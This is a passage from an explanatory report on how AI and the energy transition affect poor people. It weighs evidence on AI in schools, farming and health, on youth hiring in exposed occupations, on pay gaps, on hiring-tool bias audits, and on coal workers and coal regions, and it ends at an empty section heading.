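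The World Bank describes Rori's effect as nearly a full year of learning. In another chapter, it converts 0.12 standard deviations into 0.56 years of schooling. At that rate, Rori's effect would be 1.7 years. The test scores are more reliable than either conversion.

Ghana's result is also well above average. A synthesis of six randomised studies in five countries found a mean effect of 0.12 standard deviations. The true average may be lower, since researchers and journals are more likely to publish pilots that succeed. In Nigeria, an AI chatbot raised pupils' total scores by 0.31 standard deviations and their third-term exam results by 0.21. In Türkiye, pupils who had practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse once they lost access to it than pupils who had never had one, because many had used it to avoid thinking. A version with safeguards reduced the harm. The best results came from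 programmes in which teachers stayed involved.

In farming, the best evidence comes from a phone-based advice service in the Indian state of Odisha, which now reaches more than 7 million farmers. A randomised evaluation found better farming practices, larger harvests and fewer severe crop losses, with benefits worth 9 to 15 times the cost. The service can cost as little as $0.15 per farmer per year, which would make the gain about $1.35 to $2.25. This is an excellent use of public money, but the gain is too small to lift anyone out of poverty. The service began in 2018 and added AI later, so the trial is better evidence for cheap phone advice than for AI.

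Other farming results are far larger but less reliable. Users of Virtual Agronomist, an AI service in seven African countries, had yields 1.4 to 1.9 times those of neighbours who didn't use it. But farmers chose whether to sign up, and those who did may already have had more skill or more money for fertiliser. The bank warns of this bias. Without random assignment, there is no way to tell how much of the difference the service caused.

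Two randomised trials tested AI that examines photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, a common cause of preventable blindness. In Bangladesh, clinics with the software saw 39.5 per cent more patients a day. In Rwanda, patients were 30.1 per cent more likely to follow a referral if software graded their images than if they had to wait for a human grader. A patient who gets the result before leaving the clinic doesn't have to be traced later. Neither result measures how many people kept their sight.

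Such tools can also fail in new conditions. One eye-screening system rejected more than a fifth of the images that nurses took because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training images. In Nigeria, a tool for medical decisions recommended too many laboratory tests because it reflected the habits of doctors in rich countries. Of nearly 10,000 studies of AI in health care, only 17 tested a tool with front-line staff and real patients in a poor setting and also measured its effect on health, quality of care or cost.

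Some uses of AI can benefit people who have no access to it themselves. In Sierra Leone, health officials used machine learning to distribute medicines between clinics, which improved access to essential medicines by 19 per cent. But people can still be left out when AI relies on data from technology they lack or use irregularly. In Bangladesh, researchers used mobile phone records to try to identify the poorest households for cash payments. They found 32 per cent of them, compared with 52 per cent using a traditional survey of possessions. Random selection would have found 21 per cent. Some poor households had no phone, and others changed numbers often.

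### AI lessons and a legal right to access

At the launch, Rashmi Banga gave examples of what governments can do. She said that India and China are adding AI education to the school curriculum and that France has made access to digital infrastructure a legal right.

Schools in Beijing have had to teach at least eight hours of AI a year since September 2025, starting in primary school. Young children mainly learn what AI is and where they encounter it, while older pupils build simple projects. China's national guidance bars primary pupils from using open-ended text generators on their own. India has offered AI as an optional subject in secondary schools since 2019, and in October 2025 its education ministry announced plans to introduce AI and computational thinking from class 3 (about age eight) in the 2026–27 school year.

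Neither country can know yet whether these lessons help disadvantaged pupils get better jobs. A child who was eight in 2025 will look for work in the mid-2030s at the earliest, and nobody knows what tools people will use at work by then. The trials in Ghana and Nigeria don't show whether the lessons will help, because they tested teaching with AI, while these courses teach pupils about AI. Eight hours of lessons a year is also very little.

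AI lessons may widen gaps at first if well-equipped schools start sooner. Roughly a third of Indian schools had no internet connection in 2024–25. Rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa would find it even harder to copy India's policy, since 32 per cent have no regular electricity and 68 per cent have no dependable internet. Where nine in ten children can't read at age ten, reading lessons would probably do more to help them use AI later than AI lessons would.

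France's right to internet access has several legal sources. In 2009 the Constitutional Council held that freedom of expression includes the freedom to use online services, and it struck down a law that would have let an agency cut off people accused of illegal downloading. Under a 2016 law, households that can't pay their bills stay connected while the authorities decide on their request for aid. European Union rules also require governments to ensure that consumers can get adequate broadband at an affordable price.

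These rules mainly protect people who already have a connection or live where a company can provide one. France has very good coverage, but probably mostly because a public programme has subsidised fibre networks since 2013, and any effect of the legal right is hard to isolate. A legal right also helps people less in a country where the state can't afford to fulfil it. Nor does it give people the skills to use a computer. In 2021, about 15 per cent of people aged 15 and over in France still lacked basic digital skills.

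In Rwanda, distrust and a lack of skills had limited people's use of online services that they could already reach. Young trainers taught digital skills to nearly 42,000 people in 12 districts, and more than 75 per cent of those trained said that their skills had improved significantly. Self-reports are weak evidence of what people can do, but the programme addressed a problem that a legal right or a new mast would not have solved.

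## How AI affects jobs, pay and hiring

AI can affect people's work even if they never use it, because employers decide which tasks to give it. According to UN News, UN DESA expects AI to replace some jobs and change others, and wants governments to retrain affected workers instead of relying only on new jobs. At the launch, Assistant Secretary-General Bjørg Sandkjær warned that AI brings existing bias into hiring.

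### From tasks to jobs

A job consists of many tasks, and AI usually takes over or speeds up only some of them. Suppose a firm employs four accounts clerks who each work 40 hours a week and spend 20 of them entering invoices. If AI halves that time, the firm saves 40 hours a week, which is one clerk's work. It can dismiss a clerk or not replace the next one who leaves. It can also keep all four and have them chase late payments, or cut its fees to win more customers and hire a fifth.

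The French Treasury describes two opposing channels in DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026): AI can replace workers whose tasks it automates, and it can make workers more productive and so raise the demand for labour. The balance depends largely on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Economists call this the elasticity of demand, ε. An elasticity of 0.5 means that a price cut of 1 per cent raises sales by about 0.5 per cent. If wages are the only cost and competition forces firms to pass the whole saving on to customers, multiplying output per worker by A multiplies employment by

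A^(ε − 1).

In the example, three clerks can do the work of four, so A is 4/3. Employment falls by 13 per cent if the elasticity is 0.5, stays the same if it is 1, and rises by 15 per cent if it is 1.5. Few people would file more tax returns if accountants became cheaper, but companies may well order more software if it became cheaper.

In early 2026, the Banque de France surveyed some 7,000 French firms (Genre and Parpais, 2026). Two thirds of firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI, and 31 per cent of those users had already seen productivity gains. Over the next three years, firms expect larger gains, no significant fall in their selling prices and a moderately negative effect on employment. These expectations are consistent, because customers have little reason to buy more if prices don't fall, and a firm that needs fewer hours for the same output needs fewer people.

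Other surveys of firms are more encouraging. The Banque de France (2026) reports that euro-area manufacturers and service firms that use AI more intensively tend to expect faster employment growth. Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025) found in *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* that French firms' employment and sales rose after they adopted AI, and that occupations other researchers had classed as replaceable grew. Employment rose where firms used AI for computer security and fell where they used it for administration. But the data predate ChatGPT, and firms that grow may be taking customers from competitors that don't use AI. Firms may also adopt AI because growth gives them more money to spend on it.

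Employment in computer programming has declined over the past two years in both France and the United States, while the value the sector produces has continued to rise, according to INSEE (2026), the French statistics office.

### Which jobs are exposed

AI exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Many American studies use a score by Eloundou and colleagues, who count a task fully if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality, and count it half if the model would need extra software to do so. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, three that count fully and four that count half, scores 0.5. Exposure is not the same as job loss, for two reasons. The score doesn't account for whether an employer can afford the software, whether the law allows its use or whether customers would accept it, and employers who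 do use AI can choose to expand output instead of cutting jobs.

In May 2025, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, and the Polish research institute NASK published a refined index of how exposed occupations are to AI. The researchers sampled 2,861 of the nearly 30,000 tasks in Poland's official list of occupations and asked 1,640 workers in Poland how far AI could automate them. International experts reviewed the answers. The researchers then used a language model to score the tasks in the international classification of occupations based on the results. Occupations in the highest of the four exposure groups score high on nearly all their tasks, so little would be left for a person to do if AI automated them.

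The ILO estimates that 25 per cent of the world's workers are in occupations with some exposure to AI, with 34 per cent in high-income countries and 11 per cent in low-income ones. Only 3.3 per cent of workers are in the highest exposure group, but the share is larger among employed women (4.7 per cent) than employed men (2.4 per cent). The gap is wider in high-income countries, where the shares are 9.6 per cent for women and 3.5 per cent for men, mainly because women hold most of the clerical jobs.

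The index treats secretaries in Lusaka and Warsaw as doing much the same work, although those in Lusaka may spend more of the day dealing with paper files and visitors. Its ratings also probably understate what AI can do now, because they predate the AI agents of 2026, which can finish long tasks with little supervision.

The same pattern between the sexes appears in France, where women hold nearly 63 per cent of the 4.5 million jobs most exposed to AI, compared with 49.5 per cent of all employees' jobs (Loupia, 2026, *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l'IA*). Accounting, administrative and secretarial jobs top the list.

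People also differ in how well they could cope with losing a job exposed to AI. A software engineer with savings in a large city can usually find other work, but a 58-year-old school secretary in a small town may not be able to. Manning and Aguirre (2026), whose work Brookings describes, estimated that 6.1 million American workers have both high exposure and little ability to adapt, and that about 86 per cent of them are women.

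The low figure for poor countries is mixed evidence for UN DESA's argument. A street trader in La Paz is unlikely to lose her work to a chatbot, but AI could make people elsewhere richer while her income stays the same. Office workers in rich countries are most at risk of losing their jobs to AI. Many of them are not poor, although women are over-represented among them.

### Young workers in the United States

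*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on actual employment. The Stanford economists used records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers. They followed a fixed set of firms, which together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026 and sorted occupations into fifths by exposure to AI.

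There was no sign of mass job losses in these firms. Their total employment grew by about 6 per cent after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4 per cent. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15 per cent in July 2025, and there is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

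Nearly half of the 19 per cent gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so the figure doesn't mean that one young worker in five lost a job. The difference came from hiring rather than from more dismissals of young people, since the rate at which workers left exposed jobs fell at least as much as elsewhere. If AI is the cause, the person harmed is typically a graduate who can't find a first job.

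Brynjolfsson and his co-authors also tested other explanations. This table shows the percentage-point difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths for workers aged 22 to 25. The left column covers firms with records since 2018, and the right column those with records since 2021.

| What the comparison adjusts for | Records since 2018 | Records since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
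| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Higher interest rates from 2022 led many technology firms to stop hiring, but adjusting for these rates hardly changes the estimate. The pattern also remains without technology firms and without computer occupations. Adjusting for education matters much more, removing about half of the gap in one sample and over two thirds in the other. With all three adjustments, the range of uncertainty in the left column runs from about −19 to +3 points, so the data no longer rule out a gap of zero.

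This has two possible explanations. Young graduates may have had a few bad years for reasons unrelated to AI, such as more of them competing for office jobs. Or AI may mainly do the kind of work that people learn at university, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right, but they found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which is some evidence against the first.

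The type of AI use also matters. The economists used records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude to distinguish occupations in which people mostly hand whole tasks to AI (automation) from those in which they mostly work with it. Young people's employment fell where automation was common, and was about 10 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of automation (a standard unit of how much occupations differ). Where people mostly worked with AI, employment was flat or rising, and workers over 40 did slightly better. Neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce this pattern.

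The sample includes few very small firms and overrepresents exposed occupations, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. More and less exposed occupations had also begun to diverge during the pandemic, well before ChatGPT, but were roughly back to their earlier relation by late 2022. The three economists call their results descriptive facts, not estimates of what AI caused.

### France and Canada

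The French study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post of 8 October 2026, counts how many permanent contracts begin and end. It covers January 2019 to March 2026, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. The study used a language model to rate how exposed to AI the tasks in the French employment service's list of occupations are, taking into account the expertise, physical presence and human contact they need. Translators, journalists and word-processing operators were rated among the most exposed.

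Since November 2022, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 have fallen by 28.3 per cent in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5 per cent in the least exposed. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) adds that the study behind these figures examined over 1,500 occupations and that the gap shrinks with age. Le Monde Informatique reports that exposed jobs have lost about 75,000 permanent hires of young people a year.

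Endings of permanent contracts fell too, by 23 per cent in exposed jobs and 6 per cent in the least exposed. For example, a firm with 100 young employees might normally hire 30 and lose 30 each year. If hires fall by 28 per cent and departures by 23 per cent, about 22 join and 23 leave. After a year, the firm still has 98 or 99 young employees, but it has hired eight fewer young people than usual. This helps to explain why Banque de France's *Generative AI* reports no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

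After the same adjustment as the American figure, French hires in exposed jobs are about 22 per cent lower than if they had fallen only as much as hires in the least exposed jobs. The American figure is similar in size but measures the number of people in work rather than new contracts. Because a fall of a fifth in hiring at first reduces employment by much less than a fifth, the American divergence is larger.

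Statistics Canada found little evidence in November 2026 that AI is to blame for the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics's *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). In January, Mehdi and Frenette's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* had found that employment generally grew from November 2022 to December 2025, regardless of how exposed jobs were to AI. Almost 90 per cent of Canadian firms that adopted AI reported no change in their number of employees, according to Signal49 Research's *AI on the Horizon*.

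When youth hiring also falls in jobs less exposed to AI, that is good evidence that something besides AI is reducing it. AI may still contribute, because hiring in more exposed jobs may have fallen further. France had a decline in both groups, and the French result is based on the difference between them. Canada also had its own problems, including trade disputes with the United States and a rapid rise in young job seekers after high immigration.

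The Bank of Canada followed unemployed people and found that those from occupations highly exposed to AI have had growing difficulty finding work since 2019, although workers in these occupations lose or leave jobs about as often as others. The gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed workers widened from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 points in 2025, The Logic reports. Total employment can grow while this happens if employers hire people straight from other jobs or if more people compete for each vacancy. The comparison starts before the pandemic, so part of the change may predate generative AI.

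### Remote work and the state of the economy

Remote work is a serious rival to AI as an explanation for weaker junior hiring, because jobs that are easy to do from home are often also easy to automate, as Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) notes for France. Beginners learn less from colleagues who are at home, so managers may prefer to hire people who need no training. Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in four English-speaking countries between 2017 and 2025. According to HRD's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*, they found that AI's apparent effect on junior hiring largely disappears when it is separated from the effect of remote work.

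Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work and still found a gap of 15 to 19 points. Lambert and Schindler studied hires at a much wider range of employers, while Brynjolfsson's team studied employment at a fixed set of firms and had data up to June 2026. If AI began to affect jobs mostly in 2025, the later data would show more of its effect. But AI exposure and remote work overlap so much that small choices of method can change which one appears to be the cause. Better evidence would come from jobs where only one of them applies, such as receptionists, who have to be present but spend much of the day on tasks that AI can do.

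The business cycle also explains part of the decline. Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) attributes the overall fall in Swedish job advertisements mainly to a weaker economy. But within AI-related fields, employment of older workers is rising while young people find it harder to get a job. A general downturn would hurt jobs exposed to AI and other jobs alike, so studies that compare the two can rule it out as the explanation for a difference between them, unless office jobs are more sensitive to the cycle. These studies can't rule out a cause that affects only entry-level office jobs.

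Company announcements are weak evidence of AI's effect on jobs because, according to DG Trésor, firms sometimes blame AI for redundancies they make for other reasons. Attributing job cuts to AI makes a chief executive sound more competent than attributing them to falling sales.

Based on these studies, AI has probably reduced hiring of beginners in some occupations, but the size of the reduction is uncertain. The findings are similar in France, Sweden and the United States, so they are hard to attribute to one country's circumstances. The automation pattern in the American data is more direct evidence of AI's role than exposure scores are. The evidence against large effects on total employment is strong. The ECB's *AI and the US Labour Market* likewise finds muted effects overall and growing evidence of harm to junior workers in exposed jobs.

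Even a temporary fall in hiring can do lasting damage, because people gain skills and contacts in their first jobs. CSLS (2026), a Canadian research centre, cites many studies showing that people who enter a weak labour market earn less for years. This supports UN DESA's claim that those who miss out at the start find it hard to catch up. It also means the harm can reach graduates, who are not usually considered vulnerable.

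### Whether AI widens pay gaps

Early experiments suggested that AI would narrow differences in pay. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company that introduced an AI system to suggest replies. Agents who used it solved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. The least skilled and experienced improved by about 30 per cent, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. The system was trained on the best agents' conversations, so newcomers could use what those agents knew. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2023 among 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. Consultants with below-average scores improved by 43 per cent when they used GPT-4, and the others improved by 17 per cent.

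These results come from old models. The support system used a version of GPT-3, and GPT-4 dates from 2023. Such models were good enough to help beginners but often of little use to experts. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, found in 2025 that 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they used AI. When it repeated the experiment with later tools, the returning programmers appeared to be about 18 per cent faster with AI, though the estimate was very uncertain. By then, many programmers refused to do certain tasks without AI, which biased the sample and probably hid part of the gain. If experts now benefit as well, AI narrows differences in ability less than it did in the early experiments.

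Expertise may even become more valuable. A person who hands a whole project to AI agents has to describe it precisely and notice when the result is wrong, and both are easier with experience. The trial with Kenyan business owners, in which only the more successful ones profited from AI advice, also suggests this.

Higher productivity also doesn't guarantee higher pay. If AI lets a beginner work as well as someone with five years' experience, an employer can pay the beginner more, hire more beginners, stop paying extra for experience, or hire fewer people altogether. In the American payroll data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms adjusted the number of young workers but not their base pay. Note's *AI and the US labour market*, a summary of the ECB's analysis, reports that the gap in employment growth between jobs at high and low risk of replacement has not led to a gap in wages.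 Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to their tax records and found that AI had almost no effect on earnings or hours up to 2024.

Inequality can grow even when wage data show no change in pay, because the data include only people with a job. Suppose ten graduates each earn $40,000, and in the next group of ten, two find no work and the other eight earn $40,000. Average pay among those employed is the same and their Gini coefficient is still zero, but the coefficient for all ten graduates has risen to 0.2. Data on base pay also leave out bonuses and shares, which make up much of the income of the best-paid programmers and managers.

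The gains can also go to company owners. Suppose a firm has sales of $1 million and spends $600,000 on wages. If it pays $20,000 for AI and saves $60,000 in wages, its profit rises by $40,000 and the workers' share of sales falls from 60 to 54 per cent. Price cuts would pass some of this gain to customers, but the French firms in Genre and Parpais's survey don't expect to cut prices significantly.

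Economists who model the whole economy tend to find this risk more serious than the risk to wages. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu predicted that AI would widen the gap between income from capital and income from work. In a 2025 study, Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli of the International Monetary Fund simulated AI adoption in Britain. In their model, AI can reduce wage inequality because it displaces well-paid workers, but it increases wealth inequality because those workers own most of the shares and profit from higher returns.

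Both projections predate the most capable models. Acemoglu assumed that AI would perform only a small share of tasks profitably within ten years, which now looks too low. If AI does more of the work than he assumed, income is more likely to shift to capital, unless competition between AI suppliers drives down prices and firms pass on the savings. The data so far rule out a large effect on average wages but provide little evidence about who will receive the profits.

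### Bias in AI hiring tools

According to Inter Press Service, Sandkjær told reporters that AI often reproduces "biases that exist in the world today" in hiring, with severe implications for women's employment. For example, Amazon tried to build a recruitment tool from ten years of CVs, most of them from men. Reuters reported in 2018 that the tool had marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon's engineers could remove that rule but could not be sure that the tool would not learn a similar one, and the company abandoned the project.

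Researchers usually look for such bias with a paired-CV audit. They write a CV, make a copy that differs only in the name, and send both versions to an employer or an AI model. Because everything else is the same, any consistent difference in the response must come from the name. An audit needs hundreds or thousands of pairs, because an employer may answer one CV and not the other by chance. In the best-known audit of human employers, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent about 5,000 CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. Equally good CVs got a reply 9.65 per cent of the time with names common among white Americans and 6.45 per cent of the time with names common among Black Americans.

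Audits of AI models have also found differences by race, but most of the recent ones find a preference for women. Their results depend a good deal on the type of model and the question.

In 2024, Wilson and Caliskan at the University of Washington tested three models that rank CVs by how closely they match a job description. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85 per cent of the tests and names associated with women in 11 per cent. Names associated with Black men did worst. These models convert text into numbers and compare them, rather than writing an assessment of each CV as a chatbot does.

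In a 2025 study in *PNAS Nexus*, An, Huang and colleagues gave five chatbot models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned names and qualifications. Among equally qualified candidates, the models scored both Black and white women higher than men, and Black men lower than white men. If an employer interviewed everyone above a fixed score, these differences would change a candidate's chance of an interview by about one to three percentage points. The effect on one application is small, but a man who applies for 100 jobs could get one to three fewer interviews.

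In 2025, David Rozado asked 22 AI models to choose between two candidates for jobs in 70 professions. He swapped the names so that each CV appeared with both a man's and a woman's name. The models chose the woman 56.9 per cent of the time. They also chose whichever candidate came first in the prompt more than 60 per cent of the time, which suggests that they had little basis for choosing between similar CVs.

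Language models that appear unbiased in a simple hiring test can discriminate when the task is more realistic. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that simple instructions against discrimination worked in an artificial test but failed once they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture and an instruction to accept only the top tenth of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 per cent, in favour of Black over white candidates and women over men. Changing the models' internal representations of race and sex reduced the differences to under 2.5 per cent.

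Other recent evidence points to bias against women. Guilbeault and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that when ChatGPT wrote CVs, it presented people with women's names as younger and less experienced than men. It then rated older men's CVs more highly. A woman who asks a chatbot to draft her CV could therefore be at a disadvantage before an employer sees it.

Sandkjær is right that AI models can discriminate, but "reproduces" is too simple, because a model that only copied past decisions would not prefer women for jobs in which employers have favoured men. Developers also train models to avoid offensive or discriminatory answers, and this training may overcorrect. Audits of chatbots provide weak support for the specific warning about women, while older systems provide stronger support. Developers have since replaced all the models tested in these audits, and the direction of the bias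 could change with the next version.

### From audits to actual hiring

An audit measures how a model responds to a name, but a company may remove the names before the model reads the CVs, or use AI only to schedule interviews. It may also buy specialised software that behaves differently from the chatbot it is built on. An audit starts when the CV arrives, so it misses people who never saw the advertisement because a website's algorithm showed it mainly to men.

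Audits that use identical CVs also miss an important form of discrimination. Suppose a tool deducts points for any gap of more than a year between jobs. It will treat Anna and Andreas alike if both have the same gap, so it will pass the audit. But more women than men take time off to raise children, so the tool will reject more women. Such rules may do more harm to the groups on UN DESA's list than bias based on names, because a migrant with a foreign degree or a disabled person with long periods of illness has a CV that differs from the usual one in more than the name.

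Human supervision doesn't reliably remove the bias. In another experiment at the University of Washington in 2025, 528 people chose candidates using AI recommendations that the researchers had deliberately biased. When the bias was severe, participants followed the recommendations about 90 per cent of the time. Without AI, they chose candidates of different races at about equal rates.

The alternative to AI is often a human recruiter who also has biases, and auditing only the model can't show which is worse. Jabarian and Henkel (2025) compared the two in a field experiment with 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. Applicants were randomly assigned to be interviewed by a recruiter or an AI voice agent, and human recruiters made the final decision in both cases. Those interviewed by the AI got 12 per cent more job offers and reported sex discrimination about half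 as often. This shows that AI can make hiring feel fairer to applicants, but reports of discrimination don't measure whether hiring was unequal, and the result may not apply to jobs that depend on a long career history.

Researchers need employers' records to find out how women and minorities fare in real hiring. With these they can calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If an employer selects 12 per cent of the women who apply and 15 per cent of the men, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign rather than proof of discrimination, because applicants may differ in qualifications. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish audits that report these ratios. Wright and colleagues checked 391 of the city's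 employers in 2024 and found published audits for only 18. The law lets employers decide whether it covers their tools, so a missing audit does not necessarily mean a violation.

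## How the energy transition and climate change affect poor people

The switch from coal, oil and gas to cleaner energy takes jobs mainly from a few regions, whereas AI can change office work in most towns at once. UN DESA wants governments to help workers and communities in those regions with retraining, other jobs and social assistance, according to UN News. Most of the world's poor people live outside them. Solar power can give these people electricity for the first time if they can pay for it, but slow cuts in emissions expose them to more heat, floods and drought.

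### What displaced coal workers lose

*Job Displacement Costs of Phasing Out Coal* (Rud, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) compares more than 2,000 British miners who lost their jobs when the country's coal industry collapsed with similar manual workers in manufacturing. A year after losing their jobs, the miners earned 80 to 90 per cent less than the comparison group. Those who had found other work earned wages 40 per cent lower, according to the researchers' own summary, FREE Policy Briefs' *The Cost of Climate Change Policy* (2022). Together, these figures imply that the miners did between a sixth and a third as much paid work as the comparison group that year. Their earnings were still significantly lower after 15 years. Even with later losses given less weight, the total loss was worth four to six years of their old earnings.

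Losses were smaller in the United States, where coal employment fell by more than half between 2011 and 2021. *Transitional Costs and the Decline of Coal* (Colmer, Krause and colleagues, 2025) used government records to compare coal workers who were more and less exposed to this decline. Between 2012 and 2019, the most exposed workers lost the equivalent of 1.6 years' wages. They spent 0.37 fewer years in employment and earned 17 per cent less a year, so most of the loss came from lower pay rather than unemployment.

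The two estimates differ partly because the American study includes people who kept their jobs and covers eight years instead of fifteen. The labour market also matters, since Britain had more than 10 per cent unemployment for much of the 1980s, while American unemployment fell steadily after 2012. The British result is therefore a warning about closing mines quickly in a weak economy, but it is probably too pessimistic as a forecast for a slower phase-out.

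Workers who leave the fossil-fuel industry tend to do better than those who stay. In *Trapped or Transferred*, Hyun studied 1.35 million Americans who left jobs in fossil-fuel extraction between 1999 and 2019. When local demand for such workers fell, their earnings declined for about seven years and had only partly recovered after ten. People who stayed in the fossil-fuel sector lost nearly twice as much as those who switched to another sector. Some of this difference may reflect who was able to switch, since those who stayed were disproportionately men in jobs specific to the industry.

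Many miners are well paid and don't start out poor. The poorest people who depend on coal are often informal workers, such as those in eastern India who gather coal around the mines and sell it from bicycles. They have no employer to pay them compensation, and a study based on payroll or tax records will miss them.

### How the losses spread through a region

When a mine closes, its workers spend less in local shops, and some of the shops close too. Black, McKinnish and Sanders (2005) studied the coal boom of the 1970s and the bust of the 1980s in four American states. For every ten coal jobs lost in the bust, another 3.5 disappeared in local construction, retail and services, but fewer than two had been added for every ten coal jobs gained in the boom. So a later recovery in mining would not necessarily bring back the shops.

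Local governments also lose income, because mines often pay a large share of property and production taxes. *Supporting the Nation's Coal Workers* (2021), a paper by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, describes community leaders struggling to keep schools open and social services running after a decade of job losses.

Falling house prices make it harder to leave. Suppose a miner owes $80,000 on a house that was worth $100,000. If he sells it for $60,000, he still owes $20,000 and has no deposit for a home where there is work. Younger people who rent can move more easily, so the people who stay are older on average and need more services from a government with less money.

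### Why energy employment can still grow

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that 76 million people worked in energy in 2024, 2.2 per cent more than the year before. The sector has added 5.4 million workers since 2019, nearly three quarters of them in electricity, and solar power accounts for half of the growth in electricity jobs. Coal supply employed 8 per cent more people in 2024 than in 2019 because India, China and Indonesia expanded mining, but coal jobs in advanced economies fell by 20 per cent.

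A net gain in jobs can hide severe losses because the new jobs often go to other people in other places. Suppose a country closes mines that employ 20,000 people in one district with 100,000 workers, and solar companies hire 300 people in each of 100 other districts. The country gains 10,000 jobs, but one in five workers in the mining district loses their job. The new jobs may also come years later, pay less, or last only until a solar farm is built.

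Very few displaced workers move directly into clean energy. Curtis, O'Kane and Park (2023) examined about 300 million job changes in the United States. Moves from polluting to green jobs increased tenfold between 2005 and 2021, but fewer than 1 per cent of workers who left a polluting job took a green one. Older workers and those without a degree were less likely to make the move. Green jobs were a small part of the economy in those years, so the share of workers making this move should have risen since, but most former miners who find new work will probably find it outside energy.

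A lack of skills is a bigger obstacle to changing jobs for some fossil-fuel workers than for others. The IEA estimates that, with targeted retraining, about two thirds of oil and gas supply workers and about half of workers in the supply chains of fossil-fuel power could move to other energy jobs. The share is smaller among coal miners, especially where much of the work is informal. More than half of the companies, unions and educators in the agency's survey reported critical difficulties in hiring, so there is demand for electricians and pipefitters. But a 55-year-old miner who can't sell his house would struggle to take an electrician's job 800 kilometres away.

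### Support for coal regions in Germany and South Africa

Germany and South Africa both promised to support their coal regions, but with very different resources. Germany's parliament voted in 2020 to end coal power by 2038 and set aside up to €40 billion for the affected regions. South Africa agreed a partnership with rich countries in 2021 that began with $8.5 billion in pledges.

| | Germany | South Africa |
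|---|---|---|
| Main source of money | Federal budget | Foreign governments, mostly as loans |
| People directly affected | About 20,000 in lignite (brown coal) | About 90,000 coal miners, plus power-station staff |
| Help for workers | Payments for older workers until they can draw a pension | Transfers for permanent power-station staff, some retraining |
| Help for regions | Railways, research institutes, public agencies, local projects | Solar, wind and battery projects at old power stations, help for small firms |
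| Early results | New rail works and a medical university in Cottbus | One power station closed, with replacement jobs arriving late |

Germany's regional funding comes to about €2 million per direct lignite job. Workers aged 58 or over can receive payments for up to five years after they lose their job, and the long timetable allows many others to retire normally. In Cottbus, in the eastern mining region of Lusatia, the national railway opened a maintenance works in 2024 that is meant to employ 1,200 people, though it is unclear from the number of new jobs whether former miners get them. Critics object that state governments have also spent the money on nurseries and town-centre repairs, which residents may welcome but replace few industrial jobs.

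Most of South Africa's $8.5 billion has to be repaid and much of it is for power plants and grids, so it is not comparable to Germany's €40 billion. The coal province of Mpumalanga accounted for about 60 billion of the some 1,500 billion rand in the government's 2022 investment plan, or 4 per cent. In 2025 the United States left the partnership and withdrew about $1 billion in pledges.

The first test was Komati, an old power station in Mpumalanga that the state company Eskom closed in October 2022. The World Bank approved $497 million to dismantle the station, build solar, wind and battery capacity on the site and help the local economy, but only $10 million was a grant. Eskom moved its permanent staff to other stations, but contractors and local traders had no such protection and lost income before the new projects could employ them. South Africa has since postponed closing other stations,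 partly because of power shortages and partly because of what happened at Komati.

Money explains much, but not all, of the difference. *More Countries Are Factoring Fairness Into the Clean Energy Transition* (Berwyn, 2026) describes a UN report that found countries with trusted institutions well placed to move away from fossil fuels. A German miner can be fairly sure that a payment promised for 2035 will arrive, while years of corruption at Eskom have given people in Mpumalanga good reason to doubt such promises. The order of changes also matters, since Komati's workers would have been better off if the new employers had opened before the old one closed. A poor country can arrange that for one town at a time even if it can't afford Germany's scheme.

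### How many people lack electricity

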